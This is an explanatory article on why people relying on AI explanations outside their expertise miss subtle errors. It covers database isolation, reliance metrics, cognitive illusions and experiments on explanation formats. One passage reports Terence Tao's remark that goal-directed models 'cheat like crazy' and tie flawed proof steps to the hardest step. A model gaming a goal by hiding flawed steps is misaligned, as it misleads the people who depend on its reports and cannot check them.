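# Relying on AI explanations in unfamiliar technical fields: why subtle errors are missed and how to check for them

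## What does it mean to rely on a model's explanation in an unfamiliar field?

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and produces explanations, proofs and code. People trained in one field now use these models to learn about another. A biologist might ask a model to explain a statistical method, or a programmer might ask it to explain a database she has never run. People rely on an explanation when they act on it, or build further understanding on it, but could not have written it themselves. They rely on textbooks and colleagues in much the same way, but a model's wrong explanations are written as confidently as its right ones, and a newcomer to the field has little knowledge to check them against.

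Suppose an engineer with ten years' experience in scientific software takes over a small ticket-booking program. For each sale, the program reads the number of seats left, subtracts one and writes the new number back. She sees that if two customers buy at the same moment, two copies of the program may both read 10 and both write 9, so the count drops by one instead of two. Database specialists call this a lost update. Her database runs at a setting named Repeatable Read, and she asks a model whether that setting prevents the problem. The model's answer is yes. According to its explanation, each transaction (a group of reads and writes that the database handles as a unit) works from a fixed snapshot of the data, and if another transaction has changed the same row in the meantime, the database cancels the later one, which the program can then run again.

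All of that is correct for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. PostgreSQL's manual page *Transaction Isolation* says that a transaction at this level stops with an error if it tries to change a row that another transaction has changed since its snapshot, and the application must retry it. But the engineer is using MySQL, which has a setting of the same name. In MySQL, the snapshot covers statements that read data but not necessarily statements that change it, according to a note in *Consistent Nonlocking Reads*. For *MySQL 8.0.34*, Alvaro and Kingsbury (2023) ran randomly generated transactions against MySQL and found that lost updates occur routinely at this setting, even on a single healthy machine. They add that almost no two vendors offer the same guarantees under the name Repeatable Read, and that the SQL standard still uses its ambiguous definitions from 1992. Nothing in the explanation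 warns the engineer about this difference, so she will sell more tickets than she has seats.

Databases are an *unfamiliar field* for her because she can follow the vocabulary but cannot judge the claims from what she already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied readers in this position by asking high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They reasoned that such people know enough science to engage with an explanation but too little to solve the problem themselves. A complete outsider would find every explanation equally opaque. The mistake about MySQL is a *subtle error*, which means that the explanation remains fluent and coherent despite it, and readers need outside knowledge or a test to find it. She could have found this one by checking the MySQL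 manual or by making two simultaneous purchases on a test copy of the program.

### The answer, the explanation and the reader's own problem

The engineer received an answer, "yes", and a *justification*, the text a model gives to support an answer, whether or not that text reflects how the model arrived at it. She may need to check the answer, the justification, and whether either applies to her case, since one of these checks can pass while another fails.

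A wrong explanation for a right answer is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong at first. Suppose the booking program had sent the database a single instruction to subtract one from the current number. MySQL would have carried out both subtractions correctly, because such an instruction acts on the latest saved version of the row. The model's "yes" would have been true, but its reason would still have been false. The engineer might discover this a year later, after rewriting the program to do the subtraction itself in the belief that the database would catch any clash.

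Whether an explanation applies can also depend on facts that only the reader has. In older versions of the programming language Go, a loop created its variable once and updated it on each pass, so pieces of code that kept the variable for later use could end up sharing it by accident. From version 1.22, each pass creates a new variable, according to Go's release notes. A model's warning about accidental sharing is therefore right for some projects and out of date for others. Even with a newer version of Go installed, the behaviour depends on the language version set in the project's configuration file, according to the Go Wiki's *LoopvarExperiment*. A model that has not been given that file can only guess which behaviour applies.

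How much a reader has to check depends on what she wants to do. For a single decision, it may be enough to check the answer and whether it fits her case. If she wants to learn the subject and reason from what she has learned, the explanation also has to be sound, and there is less research on that. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) scores a justification by whether it leads a human or machine rater to judge the model's answer correctly, and Palod and colleagues also asked their participants whether the answer was correct. Both measures score a reader as right when she accepts a bad argument for a true conclusion.

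### Who works this way

Most of the evidence on how often people rely on such explanations comes from programmers describing their own habits. Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Understanding code was among the most common uses, with 42% having Claude explain existing code to them every day, compared with 55% who used it daily to find and fix faults. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, and much of this work was outside their core expertise. For example, engineers who normally worked on servers built user interfaces. The company's usage records from August also show that nearly half of the security team's use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, was for understanding code, specifically the security implications of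 unfamiliar parts of the codebase.

In the interviews, these people said they prefer to delegate tasks that are easy to verify, where, as one put it, "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also favour tasks that they know little about but think are simple. This second habit is riskier, because the results may be harder to check and it takes some knowledge of a field to tell which of its problems are simple. Keeping a count of theatre seats, for example, can look simple when it isn't. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

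They were split on whether to use the model inside or outside their own expertise. Some used it for subjects peripheral to their own, to save time on implementation. Others kept to familiar subjects because they could check the output there. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might suggest, with a flaw that only someone experienced would recognise. Both approaches are reasonable, because the model adds most in the subjects a user knows least, where she is also least able to supervise it.

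All of this is self-reported, and it comes from staff at one AI company describing their employer's product. Their responses were not anonymous. About half of the respondents had answered an open call on internal channels, which probably attracted people with strong views. The models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

Later surveys found similar habits, though they also rely on self-reports. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 what AI let them do that they could not do before. Of 331 usable replies, 24.2% described work beyond the developer's own skill, knowledge or capacity. One respondent could start on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes instead of spending days getting acquainted with it. In Bangladesh, Jahan, Alam and colleagues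 (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals, 78.1% of whom used AI to explain code. Of the 20 they interviewed, 15 asked an AI for explanations before delegating unfamiliar work to it, while only six consulted documentation or other references. Developers who ask for explanations first are preparing to judge the work with information that usually comes from the same kind of source as the work itself. One interviewee who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar tools could confirm that it behaved properly but could not vouch for the code.

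At least among beginners, AI is replacing older ways of finding answers. For the junior developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), it had replaced search engines, forums and documentation as the first place to look. The shift extends beyond professional programmers. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers. Success meant that people got what they set out to get, with evidence such as passing tests, so the figure doesn't show how much they understood of the result. In a survey of 81,000 Claude users reported by The Decoder, 48% of those who named a specific effect on their productivity cited a wider set of skills and 40% cited speed. The respondents were volunteers with personal accounts,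 and people working alone are more likely than most to report new abilities.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. *Overreliance* means accepting incorrect model output, and *underreliance* means rejecting correct output. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect.

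Some studies define overreliance more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it occurs only when a person abandons a correct first judgement for the machine's wrong one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses the same definition for teams answering questions with AI help. It reports that AI misled them 1.7% of the times they had started out correct, whereas they missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice. These reassuring numbers do not apply to the engineer with the booking program, because she had no first judgement to give up. Her mistake would not count under the narrow definition, so the broader one suits unfamiliar fields better. Its weakness, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is that counting acceptances does not distinguish people who relied on the machine from people who had independently reached the same view.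 This matters less in an unfamiliar field, where few readers will have reached any view.

A reader can score well on appropriate reliance just by agreeing more often if the model is usually right. This can be detected by measuring *discrimination*, the rate at which a reader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which they accept incorrect ones. Someone who accepts everything has a discrimination of zero, and so does someone who tosses a coin. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. With one interface, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and incorrect advice 56.2% of the time. With a richer interface, the figures were 77.4% and 64.6%. The share of good decisions rose from about 62% to 67%, but discrimination rose only from 11.6 points to 12.8, so participants had mostly become more willing to accept advice,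 whether or not it was correct.

The last measure, *false trust*, is the share of the answers a reader accepts that are in fact wrong. Palod and colleagues define it as the number of wrong answers judged correct, divided by the number of all answers judged correct. Unlike discrimination, it depends on the model as well as on the reader. If a share *e* of the explanations is wrong, and the reader accepts a share *w* of the wrong ones and *r* of the right ones, then

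false trust = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*), and discrimination = *r* − *w*.

### Two calculations

Suppose a reader sees 100 explanations, 5 of them wrong, and judges them slightly better than chance, rejecting 20% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She rejects 1 wrong explanation and an average of 9.5 right ones. That leaves 4 wrong explanations and 85.5 right ones, so about 4.5% of what she accepts is still wrong, compared with 5% if she had accepted everything.

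| Reader | Wrong accepted (of 5) | Right accepted (of 95) | False trust | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 | 95 | 5.0% | 0 points |
| Rejects 20% of the wrong, 10% of the right | 4 | 85.5 | 4.5% | 10 points |
| Rejects 80% of the wrong, 10% of the right | 1 | 85.5 | 1.2% | 70 points |

When a model errs one time in twenty, even a reader with almost no ability to tell right from wrong finds that more than 95% of the explanations she accepts are correct. A reader who catches 80% of the errors, and is no more suspicious of sound explanations, reduces false trust, the share of accepted explanations that are wrong, to about 1.2%. That improvement is only a few percentage points, so it is easy to miss in practice. If the model is wrong half the time and the first reader keeps the same habits, her false trust rises to 47%. For this reason, Palod and colleagues showed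 every participant four correct answers and four incorrect ones. They note that false trust is rare with a nearly perfect model, whether or not anyone evaluates the output.

Longer explanations are also more likely to contain an error. If an explanation has 20 steps and each is independently 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Raising that to 99% would require each step to be about 99.95% reliable. Real errors are seldom independent. A misunderstanding in the third step tends to cause errors in the fourth and fifth, and when mistakes cluster like this, more explanations are free of them. A mistake may also occur in a step that nothing else depends on. The 82% therefore illustrates how small risks add up and is not an estimate for any actual model. Under the same assumptions, a reader who can vouch for 15 of the 20 steps herself has to trust only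 the other five, which will all be correct about 95% of the time.

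## Why do subtle errors go unnoticed?

Readers can find some subtle errors by repeating a calculation or opening a cited paper, but only someone who already knows the field will notice others. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

A *slip inside a derivation* is a wrong step in an otherwise sound calculation. Suppose an AI explanation gives six hours as the time for half of a drug to leave the body, but gives an eighth as the fraction of the dose left after 24 hours. The correct fraction is a sixteenth, because the amount halves four times. A reader who only follows along may miss the mistake, even though redoing the arithmetic would reveal it and requires no pharmacology.

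A *misattributed claim* cites a real source that does not support it. For example, a model might write that a supplement prevents heart attacks and cite a clinical trial that measured cholesterol but not heart attacks. The trial exists and the authors and year are right, so confirming that the reference is real will not expose the error. The reader has to open the paper and look for the result, which takes time but often little expertise.

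A *missing condition or exception* is hard to notice because every sentence in the explanation can still be true of some case. For example, an AI explanation may describe how a program can find a name in a list of a million in about 20 steps by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. This works only if the list is sorted, but a reader won't notice the omission without already knowing the condition or happening to try the method on an unsorted list. The warning about loop variables in Go also leaves out a condition, since it holds only for some versions of the language.

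A *carried-over result* is true in one case but false in a similar one. For example, (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² is true for ordinary numbers, but a model might also apply it to matrices, which are tables of numbers with their own rule for multiplication. With matrices, *AB* and *BA* usually differ, so the correct expansion is *A*² + *AB* + *BA* + *B*². The engineer with the booking program met this kind of error when the model described PostgreSQL's behaviour but she was using MySQL.

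The last kind of error is *two concepts treated as one*. Suppose a study of 100 patients gives their average blood pressure as 130, with a standard error of 2, and a newcomer reads in a model's explanation that most of the patients were within two points of 130. This is wrong because the standard error measures the uncertainty in the average, not the spread among patients. The spread is the standard deviation, which for 100 patients is ten times the standard error, or 20 points. A newcomer who doesn't know that these are two different quantities has no reason to check which one the study reported.

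These kinds of error overlap. The MySQL mistake, for instance, could also count as a missing condition ("in PostgreSQL"). Catching slips and misattributions mostly takes effort, whereas catching the others requires knowledge that the explanation left out, or a test case that happens to disprove the claim.

### Missing an error despite knowing better

People miss errors partly because they lack knowledge, but they also overlook statements that contradict what they know. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although in the Bible, Noah built the Ark. The participants knew the story, and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that, across four such questions, they still gave the expected answer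 52.3% of the time.

Erickson and Mattson then put the wrong name at the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true or false. Errors fell to 26.5%. In a third study they varied the wrong name. People missed it more often when its meaning was closer to that of the right one, and the illusion disappeared when the statement named Nixon. One explanation is that readers compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember, and accept the sentence if enough of it fits.

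The effect has held up well. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people in total, using multiple-choice questions that always offered "can't say" as an answer. In the first, 98 students accepted the false premise in 49% of the faulty questions. Some may not have known the facts, since other students from the same population could supply the right name only about 70% of the time. In later experiments, people won or lost money on their answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly. Carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain the illusion, and telling readers to concentrate may not help much.

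A model's subtle errors are usually close in meaning to the correct term, like "Moses" in the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" In experiments, many people answer "two" even though they know the story is about Noah, but they usually notice the error if the name is "Nixon." "Standard error" in place of "standard deviation" is similarly easy to miss because it comes from the right field and fits the rest of the sentence. The experiments probably understate the difficulty in an unfamiliar field, where the reader doesn't already know the correct term.

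Speckmann and Unkelbach describe other experiments in which expertise weakened the illusion, as did print that was hard to read. But hard-to-read print also lowered the share of correct answers to ordinary questions, so it made readers more hesitant in general without clearly making them better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that people who miss the wrong name are still less confident in their answers, even when they have little chance to deliberate. A faint doubt may therefore be worth pursuing, at least where the reader has the relevant knowledge.

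### Overestimating one's own understanding

Readers are less likely to look for an error in something they believe they understand. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil showed that this belief can be unreliable. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, then rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

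Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an estimate, based on two of the original studies, that the illusion is about half a standard deviation. It also describes a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own degree subject but not everyday topics, so education does not remove the illusion.

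Researchers have replicated the fall in ratings many times but disagree about its cause. The traditional account is that people mistake knowing roughly what a thing does for knowing how it works, and that trying to explain it reveals the gaps. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, try to explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device they had tried to explain and for the others. Two further experiments added a comparison group that explained nothing, and again people who had tried to explain one thing reported knowing less about others. After writing about zippers, for example, they felt they knew less about how snow forms.

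A failed attempt to explain may therefore lower a person's confidence in general without showing her which part she got wrong. Some of the drop in confidence may have nothing to do with explaining. Meyers and colleagues point out that people often give higher ratings the first time they are asked than the second, so it is important to have a comparison group that explains nothing.

None of these experiments asked people to find a mistake, so they bear only indirectly on model explanations. A vague idea of a mechanism fits many detailed accounts of it, including false ones. Someone who knows only that a database "keeps transactions separate" has no reason to object to either the PostgreSQL or the MySQL version. Receiving an explanation may add to the problem. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners who watch an explanation are especially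 prone to overestimate what they have understood, because they assume that understanding what happens means understanding why. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

### Ease of reading and technical detail

People also take ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which participants judged whether statements were true. The statements appeared on a white background in either black ink or harder-to-read yellow ink. Participants judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones at about the level of chance.

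*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* sets out the most common explanation, which is that people have learned from experience that statements they take in easily tend to be true. Repetition makes a statement easier to take in and also makes it seem truer, and it has been studied much more than how legible the print is. Listeners also rate speech as more truthful when it is easy to understand. All of this evidence concerns single statements. It may plausibly also apply to a clear, well-organised argument of several paragraphs, but these experiments didn't test that.

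Technical detail can make an explanation more appealing even when it is irrelevant. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge, which only restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic.

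The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not experts' ratings. Experts rated good explanations lower when they contained it. A follow-up, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that longer explanations were also more satisfying, and that length and neuroscience had separate effects. When 255 people compared a good and a bad explanation side by side, they generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

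Replications support a weaker version of the original claim. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study, with a plan registered in advance, that collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original study, this one did not find that the neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. The paper also reports ratings of a single example, collected from 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022. For these students, adding the neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2. A pooled analysis of 60 experiments, cited in the paper, found a mild overall effect.

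One study reported that a picture of a brain makes the accompanying text more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) could not build on that result, so they repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. They concluded in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* that the picture has little or no influence.

In the replication by Väth and colleagues, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Some experts with years in academia gave the bad ones two or three points. Because the bad explanations were empty rather than false, the experiments show how easily people are satisfied, but not how often they would miss an error.

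*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, because readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in the argument. A newcomer may therefore accept a passage because it reads smoothly, but she may also accept one she can't fully follow because she assumes the difficult part contains the reason. Participants who first tried to write an explanation themselves gave less credit to poor explanations with jargon and judged more accurately how well they could explain.

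### A warning sign that models have removed

Good writing used to be a fairly reliable sign of good thinking. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. A model's proof looks convincing whether it is right or wrong.

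When wrong proofs are written as well as right ones, readers lose a way to screen out errors. As an example with invented numbers, say 30 of 100 human proofs are wrong, and 18 of the wrong ones and 7 of the right ones are badly written. A reader who rejects the badly written proofs accepts 12 wrong ones and 63 right ones, so 16% of what she accepts is wrong. She accepts 90% of the right proofs and 40% of the wrong ones, and the difference of 50 points is her discrimination, achieved without checking any mathematics. If all 100 proofs were equally well written, her discrimination by this method would be zero, and 30% of what she accepted would be wrong.

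Good writing was never a fully reliable sign of correctness. Well-written human proofs can contain serious errors, as the first version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem did. Bad writing was mainly useful as a quick reason to reject or delay a paper, and reviewers may have depended on such shortcuts more than they realised. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in *AI in math* (Vels, 2026) that there is a strong temptation to trust a well-formulated text. He says reviewers used to rely on authors to take responsibility for correctness, which let them concentrate on quality and relevance. As more manuscripts are written with AI, reviewers would need to check much more thoroughly, and he is not sure that they will.

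### Do model errors have signs of their own?

If models' mistakes had a recognisable character, readers could learn a new warning sign to replace the old one. Tao's remarks in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* partly suggest that they do. He said that the errors in models' proofs are often very subtle, but once found they turn out to be "really stupid", and no human would have made them. That makes them easy to recognise afterwards, but it may also make them harder to find, because a reviewer with long experience of human mistakes tends to look where humans go wrong.

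Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* in 2025 that, in her experience, models tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of research. Every model she asked made the same mistake about idempotents, which are operations that have no further effect when repeated. The models assumed that idempotents behave the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories, an abstract structure she studies, as they do in ordinary categories, which specialists know is false.

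This is a carried-over result. Readers can look for others like it by noticing when a claim about a specialised case would also be true of a simpler, better-known one. But many results do carry over, and a model may word the valid ones in exactly the same way, so this pattern can help readers decide which claims to check but not whether those claims are wrong. Riehl recognised the mistake because she knew the right answer. Comparing several models would not have helped, since they all agreed.

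Tao also told Live Science that models with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to achieve it. If so, a flaw in a proof is most likely to be in the step that gets past the main difficulty, because an honest attempt would get stuck there. An experienced mathematician usually knows which step that is, but a newcomer may not be able to distinguish it from routine algebra.

Both mathematicians were speaking from experience, and neither tested whether other readers can learn these patterns. To learn them, readers have to find out later which explanations were wrong. Mathematicians who check proofs line by line get that feedback. The engineer might notice nothing wrong until two customers buy at the same moment, and even then she might not connect the missing seat with an explanation she read months earlier. The patterns also go out of date, because Riehl described the models of 2025 and newer models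 may make different mistakes.

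## Do explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

The content of a model's explanation might still reveal errors even if its style no longer does. An explanation gives a reader steps to compare with what she knows, which a bare "yes" does not. A faulty step could alert her to a wrong answer, but a persuasive explanation could also lead her to accept one. To find out which happens more, researchers show some people only an answer and others an answer with an explanation, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers.

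In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues from the University of Washington and Microsoft found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. One of their tasks used logic questions from law-school admission tests. Newer experiments with language models have had more varied results.

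### Answers to entrance-exam problems

Palod and colleagues divided the high school graduates in their experiment into five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text R1 wrote before giving its answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read a one-sided explanation. To produce it, the researchers gave a different model R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The last group read arguments for and against the answer, written by that model.

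| What the reader saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 40.9% |

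Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, and that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and false trust was lower.

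People told right answers from wrong ones equally well with traces and with arguments for and against. Those who read traces accepted more of the right answers, while those who read both sides accepted fewer of the wrong ones. Which is better depends on how often the model errs. If the model were wrong one time in twenty and acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would be nearly equal, at about 3.7% with traces and 3.5% with arguments for and against. But out of 95 right answers, trace readers would reject about 24 and the others about 31, so reading both sides would mostly add false alarms.

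The sample is too small to rank the formats, because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. If every judgement is treated as independent, which is a simplification, the gain in discrimination is about 15 points each for traces and for arguments for and against, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +34. The paper's own statistical model, which allows for differences between people and between problems, gives a firmer result for overall accuracy. In that model, the odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with arguments for and against. However, the simple difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, with a confidence interval of −2.6 to 17.0.

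The best evidence against one-sided explanations also comes from R1. When its answer was wrong, the odds that a reader accepted it were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with arguments for and against. No format made people good at the task. The most successful groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

Participants were poor judges of what had helped them. After judging each answer, they said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the full traces, even though the one-sided explanations came from a different model that had seen R1's answer but not its reasoning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they did not, they accepted the answer 36% of the time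 and judged correctly 67% of the time. Since they rated the traces after judging the answers, they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

### What the different texts contain

One of the problems, the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *eˣ*) from −π/2 to π/2, shows why a summary might be less useful than a full trace. In its trace, R1 replaces *x* with −*x*, which turns 1/(1 + *eˣ*) into *eˣ*/(1 + *eˣ*). These two fractions add up to 1, so twice the integral is the integral of *x*² cos *x*, which is much easier to work out. A reader who would never have thought of this substitution can still check that the fractions add up to 1.

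The summary mentions a known property of such integrals and gives π²/4 − 2 as the result of the necessary calculations, but it omits the steps she could have checked. Palod and colleagues note that the companies behind the leading models generally show users something like a summary and hide the full trace.

R1's answer to this problem was correct, so the model writing the case against it had no real mistake to report. It listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in a later step, which would lead to another of the multiple-choice options. A list like this can show a reader where to look. But a model asked for objections will supply some whether or not the answer is wrong, so she can't treat their existence as evidence of an error and has to judge how good they are.

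Palod and colleagues compare the format to peer review, in which a senior reviewer reads arguments for and against a paper before deciding. But a senior reviewer usually knows the field, unlike someone relying on AI explanations in an unfamiliar one. They modelled the format on a 2024 experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues, whose title summarises its finding: *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*.

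### Differences by familiarity

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows how often they then judged the model's answer correctly.

| Reader's own rating | Answer only | One-sided | Summary | Trace | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
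| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did well without any explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. But this row contains few judgements. The 61.5% for arguments for and against appears to be 8 correct out of 13, so the apparent harm could easily be chance.

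The bottom row covers cases like the engineer with the booking program. In that row, people given one-sided explanations judged 51.2% of answers correctly, about the same as guessing, and 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong. These results best support the claim that explanations persuade without informing. They matter because a reader also gets a one-sided explanation when she asks a model to justify an answer it has already given.

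The full trace gave the same readers their best results, with 58.9% of judgements correct and false trust of 43.9%. For people unsure of their ability to solve a problem, Palod and colleagues recommend arguments for and against, but those came first only in the middle row. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this breakdown, and the gap between 58.9% and 56.7% is far too small to support a choice between the two.

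### Law-school admission questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a larger benefit. They gave 80 university students in science and engineering ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question asks about a short argument and offers four possible answers. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. The students were divided into four groups of 20 and earned money for each correct answer.

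Students who saw the model's answer and its explanation got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answer. The model alone scored 60%, so students with explanations did better than they would have by always agreeing with it, while students without them did worse. When the model was right, students with explanations chose its answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those without. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%, which the researchers call error recovery.

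Recovery is a stricter test than the one in the entrance-exam experiment, where participants only had to say whether an answer was wrong. A student who rejects the model's wrong answer but picks another wrong one has noticed the error without recovering from it. The students with explanations therefore accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, and their discrimination was at least 37 points, compared with 21 points for the best groups in the entrance-exam experiment. For students without explanations, the same reasoning gives only a lower bound of −10 points, so the exact gain from explanations is unknown.

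The recovery result calls for caution. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so at least one is probably a copying error. Separate comparisons between the groups also support the advantage in accuracy, but the paper reports no such comparisons for recovery. Each student saw only four wrong answers, and everyone got the same ten questions, so a few unusual questions could have shaped the result. Even with explanations, students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

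The explanations were also unusual because they covered the options the model had rejected as well as the one it chose. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options in one or two sentences and relate it to the argument in the question. Students could therefore read something closer to arguments for and against than a one-sided defence.

Another group read explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used in 2021, based on a commercial preparation guide. These students agreed with 68.3% of the right answers and recovered from 36.2% of the wrong ones, less than with the model's explanations. The guide explained only the correct options, so Bansal and colleagues had written explanations for the incorrect ones in the same tone and just as briefly. A student shown a wrong answer could therefore read a defence of it that sounded like an expert's.

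### Explanations that the reader can check

The two experiments differ in participants, models and explanations, so it is impossible to attribute the gap to any one of these. Fok and Weld (2023) had already proposed, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They thought it mattered much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

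In their main example, an AI says that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and draws it. Finding a path may take a long search, but a reader can follow the drawn one in moments and will notice if it runs through a wall. A valid path confirms the AI's claim, but a bad path does not prove that no good one exists.

It also fails if the question changes slightly. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest. A path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that showing this one path would not help, but showing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test the prediction, but showing all three paths resembles the law-school experiment, where the model commented on all four options.

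Two explanations can take the same form even though only one lets a reader check the answer. Fok and Weld describe an AI that answers by highlighting text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

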